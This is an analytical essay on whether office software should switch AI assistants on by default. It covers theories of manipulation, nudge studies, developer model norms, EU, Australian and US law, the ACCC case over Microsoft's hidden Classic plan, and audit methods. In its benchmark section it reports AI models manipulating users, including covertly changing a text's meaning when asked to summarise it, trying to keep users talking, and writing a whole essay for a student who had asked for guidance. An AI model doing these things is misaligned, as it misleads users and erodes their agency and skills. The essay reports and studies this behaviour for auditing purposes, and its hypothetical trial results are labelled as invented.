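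In *Online Manipulation* (2019), the technology ethicists Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open. The hidden plan is manipulation by this definition, because it exploits people's tendency to choose from the options in front of them. The returning assistant is not, because the user can see exactly what it is doing. The button usually isn't either, but a maker could put it where people are used to clicking for something else, as Google Keep did with its floating button. That would exploit a habit people aren't thinking about.

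The philosopher Marcia Baron gives a broader account in *Manipulativeness* (2003). She counts deception as manipulation, but also pressure to acquiesce, such as wearing a person down until she agrees in order to be left alone. This pressure need not be secret. The assistant panel that keeps coming back is a mild example, and it gets worse with each return.

| Test | Button | Returning assistant | Hidden plan |
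|---|---|---|---|
| Better off, as judged by themselves | Passes | Depends on whether those who give in are glad | Fails for customers who wanted the old plan |
| Publicity | Passes | Arguable | Fails |
| Hidden influence | Passes, unless it exploits a habit | Passes | Fails |
| Pressure or deception | Passes | Fails | Fails, as deception |

The main disagreement is over the assistant that returns after the user dismisses it. Susser and his colleagues could reply that nagging is a different wrong from manipulation and that using one word for both blurs a useful distinction. That seems right as a matter of definition, but a company that promised only to avoid hidden influence could keep its promise and still reopen the panel every morning. Whatever we call this, there is reason to object to it, because the company is treating the user's decision as a delay.

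The tests also differ, though less visibly, over why the hidden plan is wrong. Under the first, it is wrong because it harms particular customers, so a maker could answer a complaint by showing that most people who moved to the AI plan are happy with it. Under the other three, their satisfaction doesn't answer the complaint, because the maker got their agreement by concealing an alternative. Even a satisfied customer may reasonably resent not having been able to refuse.

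### Does it help to tell people?

If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, a software maker should be able to fix the problem by disclosing the influence. The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected in 2009 that disclosure would make nudges less effective, because they "work best in the dark". A worker who learns that her employer's software is steering her might resist, or at least stop and think.

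Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Each experiment compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a message disclosing it, and 103 of the effects involved defaults. Disclosure did not weaken the nudges and, if anything, strengthened them slightly, by about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

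The increase is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when the analysis included only experiments that had a group with no nudge. Some of the messages had asked participants to help the researchers, which probably made people more cooperative. A notice that a software company had turned on a feature to raise its usage figures would be unlikely to have that effect. Only two of the 117 effects came from the field, and most of the rest involved small or hypothetical stakes. Still, the experiments do not support Bovens's suspicion about defaults.

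One possible explanation, which Bruns and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a message gets people to think, which reduces inertia, but can also make the default look more like a recommendation. If so, the net effect may depend on who is recommending. People may trust a software company with an assistant to sell less than they trust a university experimenter.

These results help the case for the publicity test, because they suggest that a maker can be honest about a default without losing much. They also pose a problem for the theory of hidden influence. Suppose a program announces, "We have turned on email summaries. You can turn them off in Settings." Under that theory, the default is now acceptable because its influence is in the open. But if just as many people keep the summaries, many of them because they never get round to opening Settings, the announcement has changed the theory's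 verdict while changing little for those people. Similarly, the warnings given to writers failed to protect them from slanted suggestions.

Disclosure also doesn't seem to make people feel less free. Bruns and colleagues found 17 effects of disclosure on negative reactions, such as feeling that a nudge threatens one's freedom, and the average was close to zero (g = 0.05, interval −0.01 to 0.10). But these effects compare people who knew about a nudge with people who did not. Testing whether the default itself makes people feel less free requires a comparison with no default.

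The experiments described earlier offer some indirect, mixed evidence. In the tutoring experiment, unrequested help made people feel they had less choice, while in the cookie-banner experiment, extra steps made people feel more in control. A software maker that tested its defaults by asking users how free they felt could therefore end up keeping the extra steps.

### When approval comes afterwards

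The phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify when people are supposed to judge. Many have no opinion about an assistant they have never used, and once it has been on by default, the default may have shaped their opinion.

Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults and the ethical debate about them. He cites two studies in which a default kept affecting behaviour after the researchers restored the original conditions, and concludes that defaults can change people's preferences as well as the choice at hand. For example, someone who always gets a thicker dessert may come to like thick desserts. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a default is legitimate if most people endorse it, because people can come to endorse a default just because it stayed in place.

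Turning on an AI assistant by default can shape the preferences people later use to judge it. Suppose a company turns on AI summaries in one office and leaves them off in another. A year later, most people in each office prefer the setting they were given. If the software's maker surveyed only the first office, it could report that users approved of the summaries.

Sunstein addressed this in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018). He argues that the test works well when people have clear preferences beforehand, or when they have trouble with self-control and want help. But when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or form their preferences in response to the nudge, the test leaves the designer with more than one acceptable option. The test therefore gives the least guidance for new products, about which few people have settled views.

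Defenders of defaults can reply that something shapes every preference, and that nobody can judge an assistant without trying it. The participants in the Bing experiment who found the search engine better than expected had corrected a mistake. Ignoring all later approval would mean ignoring everything people learn from experience. This is a fair reason to treat later approval as weak evidence instead of no evidence. It counts for more from someone who has recently worked without the assistant and could easily have said no, and for very little from someone who clicked "keep" on a pop-up to dismiss it.

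### Opt-in steers too

Leaving an assistant off by default also affects users, though critics of default assistants often write as though it were neutral. In the small model of inertia described earlier, fewer than half of the employees who wanted the assistant had turned it on after six months of opt-in. Some of those who hadn't might have benefited a great deal. A dyslexic employee who never discovers that her software can rework a dense report misses out on that help, and her loss won't appear in any record of complaints.

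A rough calculation shows how the two losses compare. Take 100 employees who never look at the setting. Suppose that 30 of them would want the assistant, which would save each of them 5 minutes a week, and that it would cost each of the other 70 one minute a week in distraction. Under opt-out, the group gains 30 × 5 = 150 minutes and loses 70, for a net gain of 80. Under opt-in, it gains nothing. In general, if *p* is the share who want the assistant, G the gain to each of them and L the loss to each of the others, opt-out does better in total when

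p > L / (L + G).

This is Horvitz's rule for interruptions, but it uses a share of people instead of a probability. The threshold here is one-sixth, so opt-out is the better default even though 70% of the group would be better off without the assistant.

People disagree about whether that justifies the default. Adding up minutes assumes that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, and someone who loses a minute a week can fairly ask why she should give it up for her colleague's convenience. Lemken gives a larger example from German energy supply, where a greener default contract might benefit people overall but leave some households with higher bills that don't reflect what they care about.

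Asking people to make an active choice would avoid much of this. If a ten-second question gave each of the 100 employees the setting she wanted, the group would spend about 17 minutes answering once and gain 150 minutes every week. Lemken also concludes that making people choose can reduce both the losses and the damage to autonomy. In studies that tested opt-in, opt-out and active choice, he found that active choice tended to produce results closer to those of the default the designer did not want than to those of the default she did. If the pattern carried over to software, opt-out would take people further than opt-in from what they choose when asked. It may not carry over, though, because the studies covered very different behaviours and researchers tend to pick goals that few people pursue unprompted.

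Asking users to choose, instead of setting a default, also has problems. People can't answer well about a tool they have never tried, and a program with forty features can't ask about each one before it opens a document. Lemken thinks that people who have made an active choice tend to rationalise it and are then less likely to reconsider. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. In a study he describes, tourists on an Indonesian island were asked to contribute to conservation, and suggesting a typical amount seemed to matter more than whether the form asked them to agree or to refuse.

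### What the developers ask of their models

The companies that build AI models have published norms of their own, and some of them resemble the philosophers' tests.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. "Human agency" is now one of the document's five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for people's immediate approval or privately decides what they "really" want (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). In OpenAI's example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has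 already made.

That last rule is also a good one for defaults. A company that turns on an assistant because it expects people to like it eventually is treating its prediction as the users' decision. Under the rule, the company can still make predictions, but it should probably ask users at some point.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with reliance more directly. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage more engagement or reliance than is in a person's genuine interest, and it regards reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they are good for us and not out of compulsion.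 Anthropic also includes a version of the publicity test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Both companies thus rely on what a person would endorse on reflection, and both face the problem that a year of use can change what she endorses. They are also describing how they aim for their models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

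The larger limitation for office software is that the Spec covers the model's behavior rather than the product's design. OpenAI calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and most of the October 2025 version consisted of direct instructions to the model. By "defaults", OpenAI means there how the model behaves unless someone instructs it otherwise. The company that makes a word processor decides whether it opens with an assistant panel. Anthropic's constitution likewise concerns Claude's character and conduct.

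If a software maker instructs Claude to tell users, falsely, that a discount on the AI plan is about to expire, Claude should refuse under the constitution, because companies that build on Claude may adjust its behaviour but may not use it to manipulate their own users. If the maker puts the same false warning in an ordinary pop-up, no model is involved and the constitution doesn't apply. All three test cases are of this second kind. The constitution's norms would cover when a product offers help only if the model itself makes that decision, for example if an agent watches someone write and decides when to offer a draft.

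Microsoft, which makes both a large office suite and some of the models inside it, drew the same boundary in September 2026, when it opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code applies to the models and not to the products that contain them. For example, it would cover what the MAI model built into GitHub Copilot does there, but not the rest of Copilot. It also would not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses. Microsoft is not yet training its models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

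A clause in the draft requires an MAI model working autonomously to have an agreed stopping condition, and forbids it from starting again after that point without renewed authorisation. Oddly, no such rule stops an assistant panel from reopening after someone has closed it.

### Norms for defaults

The arguments support the following norms for the settings themselves, some more firmly than others.

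1. Show every available plan, including the one without AI, on the screen where people choose. Any other design depends on customers not knowing their options.
2. Tell people that an assistant is on, who turned it on and how to turn it off. The experiments suggest that this costs the maker little, though it won't do much for people who keep a setting through inattention.
3. Make turning an assistant off as easy as turning it on. This is contested at work, where an employer may have good reasons to control the setting.
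4. Treat a refusal as lasting. This is contested, because a maker can argue that a much better assistant is a new offer, and those who define manipulation as hidden influence would not call an open reminder manipulative.
5. Leave the maker's usage targets out of the decision. Companies may profit from a helpful default, but they should be able to say that they would have chosen the same setting if extra use had earned them nothing. This is contested by anyone who thinks that promoting one's own product is ordinary business as long as the customer can refuse.
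6. Turn a feature on by default only if users would choose it when well informed. This is contested in its details, since "users" could mean most of them or those with the most to gain, and the maker has to guess what they would choose.
7. Where nobody can make that guess with confidence, let people try the assistant for a while and then ask them, with "off" as prominent as "on". This is contested because the question interrupts everyone, and because the trial may shape the answer.

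## What does the law require of default settings?

The EU, the United States and Australia have no general law on whether software may have an AI assistant switched on by default. Some of the norms just listed have legal counterparts, but these apply only to certain companies, customers or kinds of harm. Several protect only consumers, meaning people who buy for themselves, so they don't cover software that an employer buys for its staff.

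### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. This limits how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the app had made children's accounts public by default.

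Article 25 applies to AI assistants in office software because emails, files and meetings contain personal data. But the duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. At work this is usually the employer, while the software company processes the data on its behalf. Microsoft may therefore choose a default for which the employer is legally responsible. In their 2020 guidelines on Article 25, Europe's data protection authorities expect organisations that use off-the-shelf software to assess its risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit their purposes. An employer will struggle to do this if its administrator hasn't read the notice.

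How much Article 25 restricts default settings depends on the purpose of the processing, which the employer chooses. If the purpose is to answer employees' questions about their own files, the assistant needs access to those files. It is less clear why the assistant must read every incoming email in advance for someone who never looks at the summaries. A button that floats over a spreadsheet and processes no data until someone clicks it probably raises no issue under Article 25, even if it annoys users.

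### Deceptive interfaces and unfair sales

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including asking users again to make a choice they have already made. An assistant panel that keeps reopening fits that description, but the ban applies only to online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. Microsoft's LinkedIn is an online platform, but Word and Outlook are not, because a document or an email normally goes only to people the user picks. The ban also excludes practices that the GDPR or consumer law already covers, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness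 Act* (2026) describes the resulting gap as deliberate.

Consumer law fills part of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any business that sells to consumers in the EU. The practice must be likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. Paying for a more expensive plan clearly counts. It is less certain that leaving a free assistant switched on does, although the Commission's 2021 guidance interprets the term broadly. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) recommends widening the directive's definition of a commercial practice to cover all designs and interactions that people encounter online.

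EU consumer law has a stricter rule for defaults that cost money. Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a seller needs the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the seller infers consent from a pre-ticked box, the buyer can get the extra payment back. The rule doesn't cover a free assistant, and it probably doesn't cover one whose cost is included in the subscription price.

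Both directives protect someone who subscribes to Microsoft 365 at home, but not when she uses the same programs under her employer's contract.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects workers as well as consumers. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the maker did not intend the distortion, because it covers techniques that have this "effect".

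The Commission's guidelines on the article, also from February 2025, cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be reversed, and whether small effects add up. This leaves some room to argue that losing a skill counts, since a translator who could no longer work unaided would have suffered a lasting economic harm.

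She would still have to show that the AI system used a manipulative technique, and offering to finish her sentences is not obviously one. The secretly slanted writing assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment are closer to manipulation, since most people didn't notice the slant, but a modest shift in someone's opinion of social media would hardly count as significant harm. The article also concerns what an AI system does, so it doesn't cover a misleading pop-up written by the marketing department unless the pop-up is part of how the system works. The ban is very unlikely to apply to an ordinary assistant that is on by default and does what it appears to do.

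### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on November 11, 2026, would go further for consumers. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it would not apply before 2028.

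Article 10 of the proposal resembles the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive interfaces but covers every business with an online interface for consumers. An accompanying list names ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that these include deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The panel that reopens every morning, which the philosophers disagree about, would therefore be illegal in consumer products. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU.

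*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A regulator could then object to a design that keeps people using an assistant, even if they never pay for it. The paper leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

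Article 17 comes closest to addressing reliance. It covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and certain interactions with AI. The main requirement for adults is that they can turn these features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Kids Act, a parallel proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

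The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, argued that many adults like these features, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language, and that the off switch would have to be "very visible". Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, objects that making users switch the features off themselves shifts responsibility onto them. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, expects another "stupid cookie banner" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, shares this worry but calls the general ban on manipulative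 design ambitious.

This is a dispute between opt-in and opt-out. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred opt-in, but people who already want action are not a representative sample of the public. The search-engine experiment is more useful. If a third of people never think about a setting, a visible switch will help them only if the software prompts them to choose at some point, which is what van Sparrentak dreads.

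An assistant that drafts emails may not fall under Article 17. People can rely on it too much without using it compulsively, and rules about attention are a poor fit for a program they open because their job requires it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could be unlawful under Article 10 even if it has an off switch. If it couldn't, companies could defend manipulative designs by pointing to the switch.

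### The cheaper plan behind "cancel"

The best-documented case over an AI assistant in office software concerns its price. Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on October 31, 2024. The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft announced the changes in a blog post and sent two emails to customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically.

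The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft's Australian company and its American parent in the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft's emails and post gave customers two options: accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. To find it, customers had to open the subscriptions page of their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

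The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million people and deliberately hid the Classic plan to get more of them onto more expensive plans. The ACCC learned of the Classic plan largely from customers who found it while cancelling. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, argues that few people would start cancelling without good reason, because so many depend on the programs and have few substitutes.

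Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 it apologised to subscribers, conceded that it could have been clearer about the Classic plans, and offered to refund the difference to people who moved to one by the end of the year. The regulator had asked the court for penalties, redress for customers and orders against Microsoft. It is for the court to decide whether the messages broke the law and what penalty, if any, to impose.

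If all 2.7 million customers had paid the extra A$40 or A$50 for one year, Microsoft would have taken between A$108 million and A$135 million more. The true figure must be lower, since some people cancelled or found the Classic plan, and others would have chosen Copilot anyway. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach.

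Inertia had a large effect here, because customers who did nothing got Copilot and the higher bill. The ACCC's complaint is that Microsoft misled customers about their options, not that it renewed subscriptions automatically or switched Copilot on. If the emails had described the Classic plan clearly, the ACCC would not have this complaint, but many of the same people would probably still have ended up paying for Copilot.

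Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a similar investigation on July 29, 2026. According to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026), the regulator is examining whether Microsoft obscured the cheaper plan. *UK regulator probes Microsoft over copilot pricing* (The News International, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns personal and family customers. The Australian case likewise excludes business subscriptions.

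### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the GDPR's article on defaults, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so Section 5 may protect some employers too.

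A free assistant that is on by default is not deceptive if it has an honest label and an off switch. It would probably not be unfair either, because people can avoid any injury by turning it off. A lawyer might argue that people can't reasonably avoid harm from a setting they never think about, but would still have to show a substantial injury. A few lost minutes a week, or a skill that may have faded, would be hard to prove.

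The FTC has had more success where an interface costs people money. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) to settle a case over Prime, its subscription service. The FTC had accused it of enrolling people without their consent and making them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and a cancellation process that is as easy as signing up. The cancellation requirement follows the norm that turning something off should be as easy as turning it on, but it applies to a paid subscription.

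Americans who object to a free default have tried privacy law instead. In *Thele v. Google*, a complaint filed in California in November 2025, a Gmail user alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant for Gmail, Chat and Meet without telling people, and had so intercepted their private communications. The complaint relied on a 1967 state law that restricts recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent. That month, Google responded to similar claims online by denying that it had changed anyone's settings. Even if such a claim succeeded completely, it would establish only that Google had read messages without permission. The claim would largely disappear if the assistant ran entirely on the user's computer and sent nothing to its maker, but any effect on the user's writing would remain.

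### Bundling, and why Europe is exempt

Competition law also protects business customers, and it treats defaults as a source of market power. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's search monopoly case against Google barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, Search or Chrome, but still allowed it to pay for default placement. That month, the European Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. The Commission had been concerned that Teams gained an advantage over rivals because customers who bought the suites got it whether or not they wanted it.

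In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority was concerned that Meta was steering its existing users to the assistant instead of attracting them on merit. It also said users might become functionally dependent on Meta AI, whose answers may become more useful as it learns about them. Official recognition of dependence as a problem is rare. But competition law objects to dependence mainly because it shuts out rivals, so the authority would not be concerned about a user who depended equally on three competing assistants.

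These cases may be relevant to Microsoft's unexplained decision not to install the Copilot app automatically in the European Economic Area. Microsoft states in its notice to administrators that it has identified no compliance considerations. Data protection alone is a weak explanation, because Britain has kept nearly the same rule on data protection by default and is not exempted in the notice. By late 2025, by contrast, Google was leaving Gmail's "smart features" off by default in Britain, Switzerland and Japan as well as in the EEA.

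The Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition-style obligations on "gatekeeper" platforms (AKD, *The Digital Fairness Act*), is another possible explanation for the exemption. It covers Windows, so Microsoft must let people easily uninstall apps and change defaults that steer them to its own services. But the Act doesn't obviously require the exemption, because letting people remove an app is different from not installing it. Microsoft may simply have wanted to avoid a dispute with EU regulators.

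### When the employer agrees for the worker

Most office workers use an assistant whose terms their employer accepted. Consumer law treats the employer as the customer, so a worker who objects to a default has no purchase to complain about. The GDPR protects her as an individual, but seldom by requiring her consent. Europe's data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent is usually invalid. Employers generally rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in running the business efficiently. If an employer relies on legitimate interest, a worker can object to the processing on grounds relating to her own situation, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

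It makes sense not to accept consent from people who can't refuse, but as a result an employer can introduce an assistant without asking anyone. Microsoft advises administrators to tell users about the Copilot app before it arrives, "to avoid surprises and improve adoption", but doesn't suggest asking whether they want it.

Some countries give employees a collective say in workplace technology. In Germany a works council, which employees elect, must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT, because the employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. An assistant in the employer's own software, with usage reports for managers, would probably require the council's agreement. That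 right comes from the monitoring, and the council has no equivalent right based on the risk that the assistant might weaken people's skills.

The other rules have the same limit. An employer could switch on a free assistant, tell everyone, restrict the data it reads and let each person turn it off with one click. The assistant might never mislead anyone, and rival assistants might work just as well in the same programs. Two years later, the trainees might still be unable to write a report without it. None of these rules would clearly forbid what the employer or the software company did, or require either of them to check whether the trainees can still do the work.

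## How could an audit tell a useful default from a harmful one?

No law requires such an audit, but a software maker, an employer or an outside researcher could carry one out. The quickest method is to check the settings screens, which needs only a few people and some test accounts. Auditors can also test the assistant's behaviour with standard prompts. Neither method shows what happens to users, and finding that out takes a trial lasting months.

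### Inspecting the settings

Researchers and governments already run sludge audits, which are structured searches for needless friction. In *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, Mills, Whittle and colleagues (2023) counted the clicks it took to open and to delete an account with 14 online services, then divided the first number by the second. Under their "equal clicks principle", a service should be as easy to leave as to join, so a ratio below 1 is a warning sign. Eight of the 14 services fell below 1, including Spotify, which took four clicks to join and 19 to leave.

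A second researcher repeated the audit about seven months later and got some very different counts. Deleting a Spotify account now took nine clicks, while deleting a Facebook account took 24, up from nine. Both researchers had kept returning to the same menus and had to experiment or search the web to find the way out. One person's count is therefore unreliable. It would be better to have several people try and report the range, since a wide range suggests the off switch is hard to find.

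The ratio of clicks needed to turn an assistant on to clicks needed to turn it off is uninformative when the assistant is on by default. Turning it on takes no clicks, so the ratio is zero whether turning it off takes one click or forty. A fairer comparison is between turning the assistant off and turning it back on. If turning it off means clearing eight checkboxes and turning it back on takes one click on a pop-up, the design favours keeping it on.

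Counting clicks also misses some of the difficulty. Cancelling Amazon Prime took only six clicks, but customers met repeated invitations to stay along the way. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024), which draws on sludge audits by 16 governments, distinguishes four psychological costs, all of which can arise with an assistant. Finding the right menu is a search cost, working out whether to "unpin" Copilot or disable it is a decision cost, understanding which other features will disappear with it is a cognitive cost, and having to ask a manager to turn it off in a meeting is an emotional cost.

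Some friction is reasonable. The NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* notes that nobody should be able to delete all their files in one click. A warning makes sense before an assistant erases a user's saved work, but not before it hides a button. Atzori (2025) argues in *Measuring Administrative Friction* that existing models for sludge audits are vague and hard to apply. Auditors can reduce that problem by writing down beforehand which steps they will count and which they consider justified.

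To test whether an assistant stays off once a user has turned it off, auditors need at least two accounts for each product, one with the setting left untouched and one with the assistant turned off. They should check both after every update, at renewal, on a second computer and after a month, and log each invitation to turn the assistant back on. If the assistant comes on in the untouched account, the maker has changed the default, whereas if it comes on in the other, the maker has overridden a refusal. For office software, auditors should repeat the test with an administrator's account, because a refusal and an untouched setting may have the same value, as in SharePoint.

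### Testing how the assistant behaves

Even with faultless settings, the assistant could still turn a cautious memo into a confident one. Researchers test for such behaviour with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and used three AI models to judge the replies. The 14 models they tested, all now old, showed these behaviours 48% of the time on average. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it, and this is also the behaviour that matters most in a word processor.

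*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025. The average rate was about 29% in English. Models may have improved, but the two benchmarks' averages aren't comparable because the newer one has more categories and different prompts. The highest rate, about 75% in English, was for "user retention", which covers attempts to befriend the user. Both benchmarks use prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

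Other benchmarks measure whether a model leaves people in charge. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) generated 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and encouraging learning. A scoring model starts each reply at ten points and deducts points for each fault. In the learning tests, the simulated user asks for guidance but not the answer, and a reply that gives the answer loses seven points. The 25 models averaged 33.5% on these tests. They typically explained the method and then stated the answer.

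Scores can change sharply between model versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A maker can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the interface, so auditors need to record the date and model version with each result and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

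The newest of these benchmarks, ImpactBench (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026), combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Ten models held 48,540 conversations, of up to six turns each, with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. On learning and skills, those figures fell to 45.9% and 16.3%. Models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the relevant tests. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay.

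Giving a finished answer without teaching the method is a failure when the user is a student, but it is what the product is for when a sales manager wants a spreadsheet formula. An auditor of office software therefore can't simply reuse scores that measure learning, and would have to write tests in which the user has said that she wants to learn the method or make the decision herself.

The scoring is also uncertain. ImpactBench's automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and outside experts found the example conversations an adequate test in only 20 of 33 assessments. All ten models failed every test for one set of harmful behaviours, which involved intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before attributing the failures to the models. They also stress that they measure what models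 do and not what happens to people, which means a model could pass a test of support for learning without helping anyone learn.

Most benchmarks test a model through its API, the connection programmers use, rather than through the product people see. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding the published system prompts and changing the settings did not reliably close the gap.

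Auditors can't apply a standard correction to results from API tests, because a model may behave better or worse there than in the chat interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the chat interface did worse. Results also depend on the task. According to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), tests of one kind of manipulation in one setting systematically miss the main pattern. To audit an office assistant, auditors therefore need to type the prompts into the actual word processor and mail program, and test summaries and scheduling as well as drafts.

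### A hypothetical trial of the default

Even an assistant that passes all these tests could leave people dependent on it. The following trial is hypothetical, and its results are invented.

A company sells a word processor with an AI assistant and opens thousands of new accounts a month. It randomly assigns each new account to start with the assistant on, with it off, or with an active choice at first launch. Anyone can change the setting at any time, so the company randomises only the starting point, not access. After three months, everyone must choose "on" or "off", with neither preselected, before opening their next document. The company then records who uses the assistant over the following month.

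| Starting setting | Using it in month 3 | Using it in the month after everyone chose |
|---|---|---|
| On | 60% | 35% |
| Active choice | 33% | 32% |
| Off | 15% | 30% |

The gap between the "on" and "off" defaults fell from 45 points before the choice to 5 points after it. Inertia accounted for 40 points of the original gap, and the remaining 5 mean that three months with the assistant changed what some people wanted.

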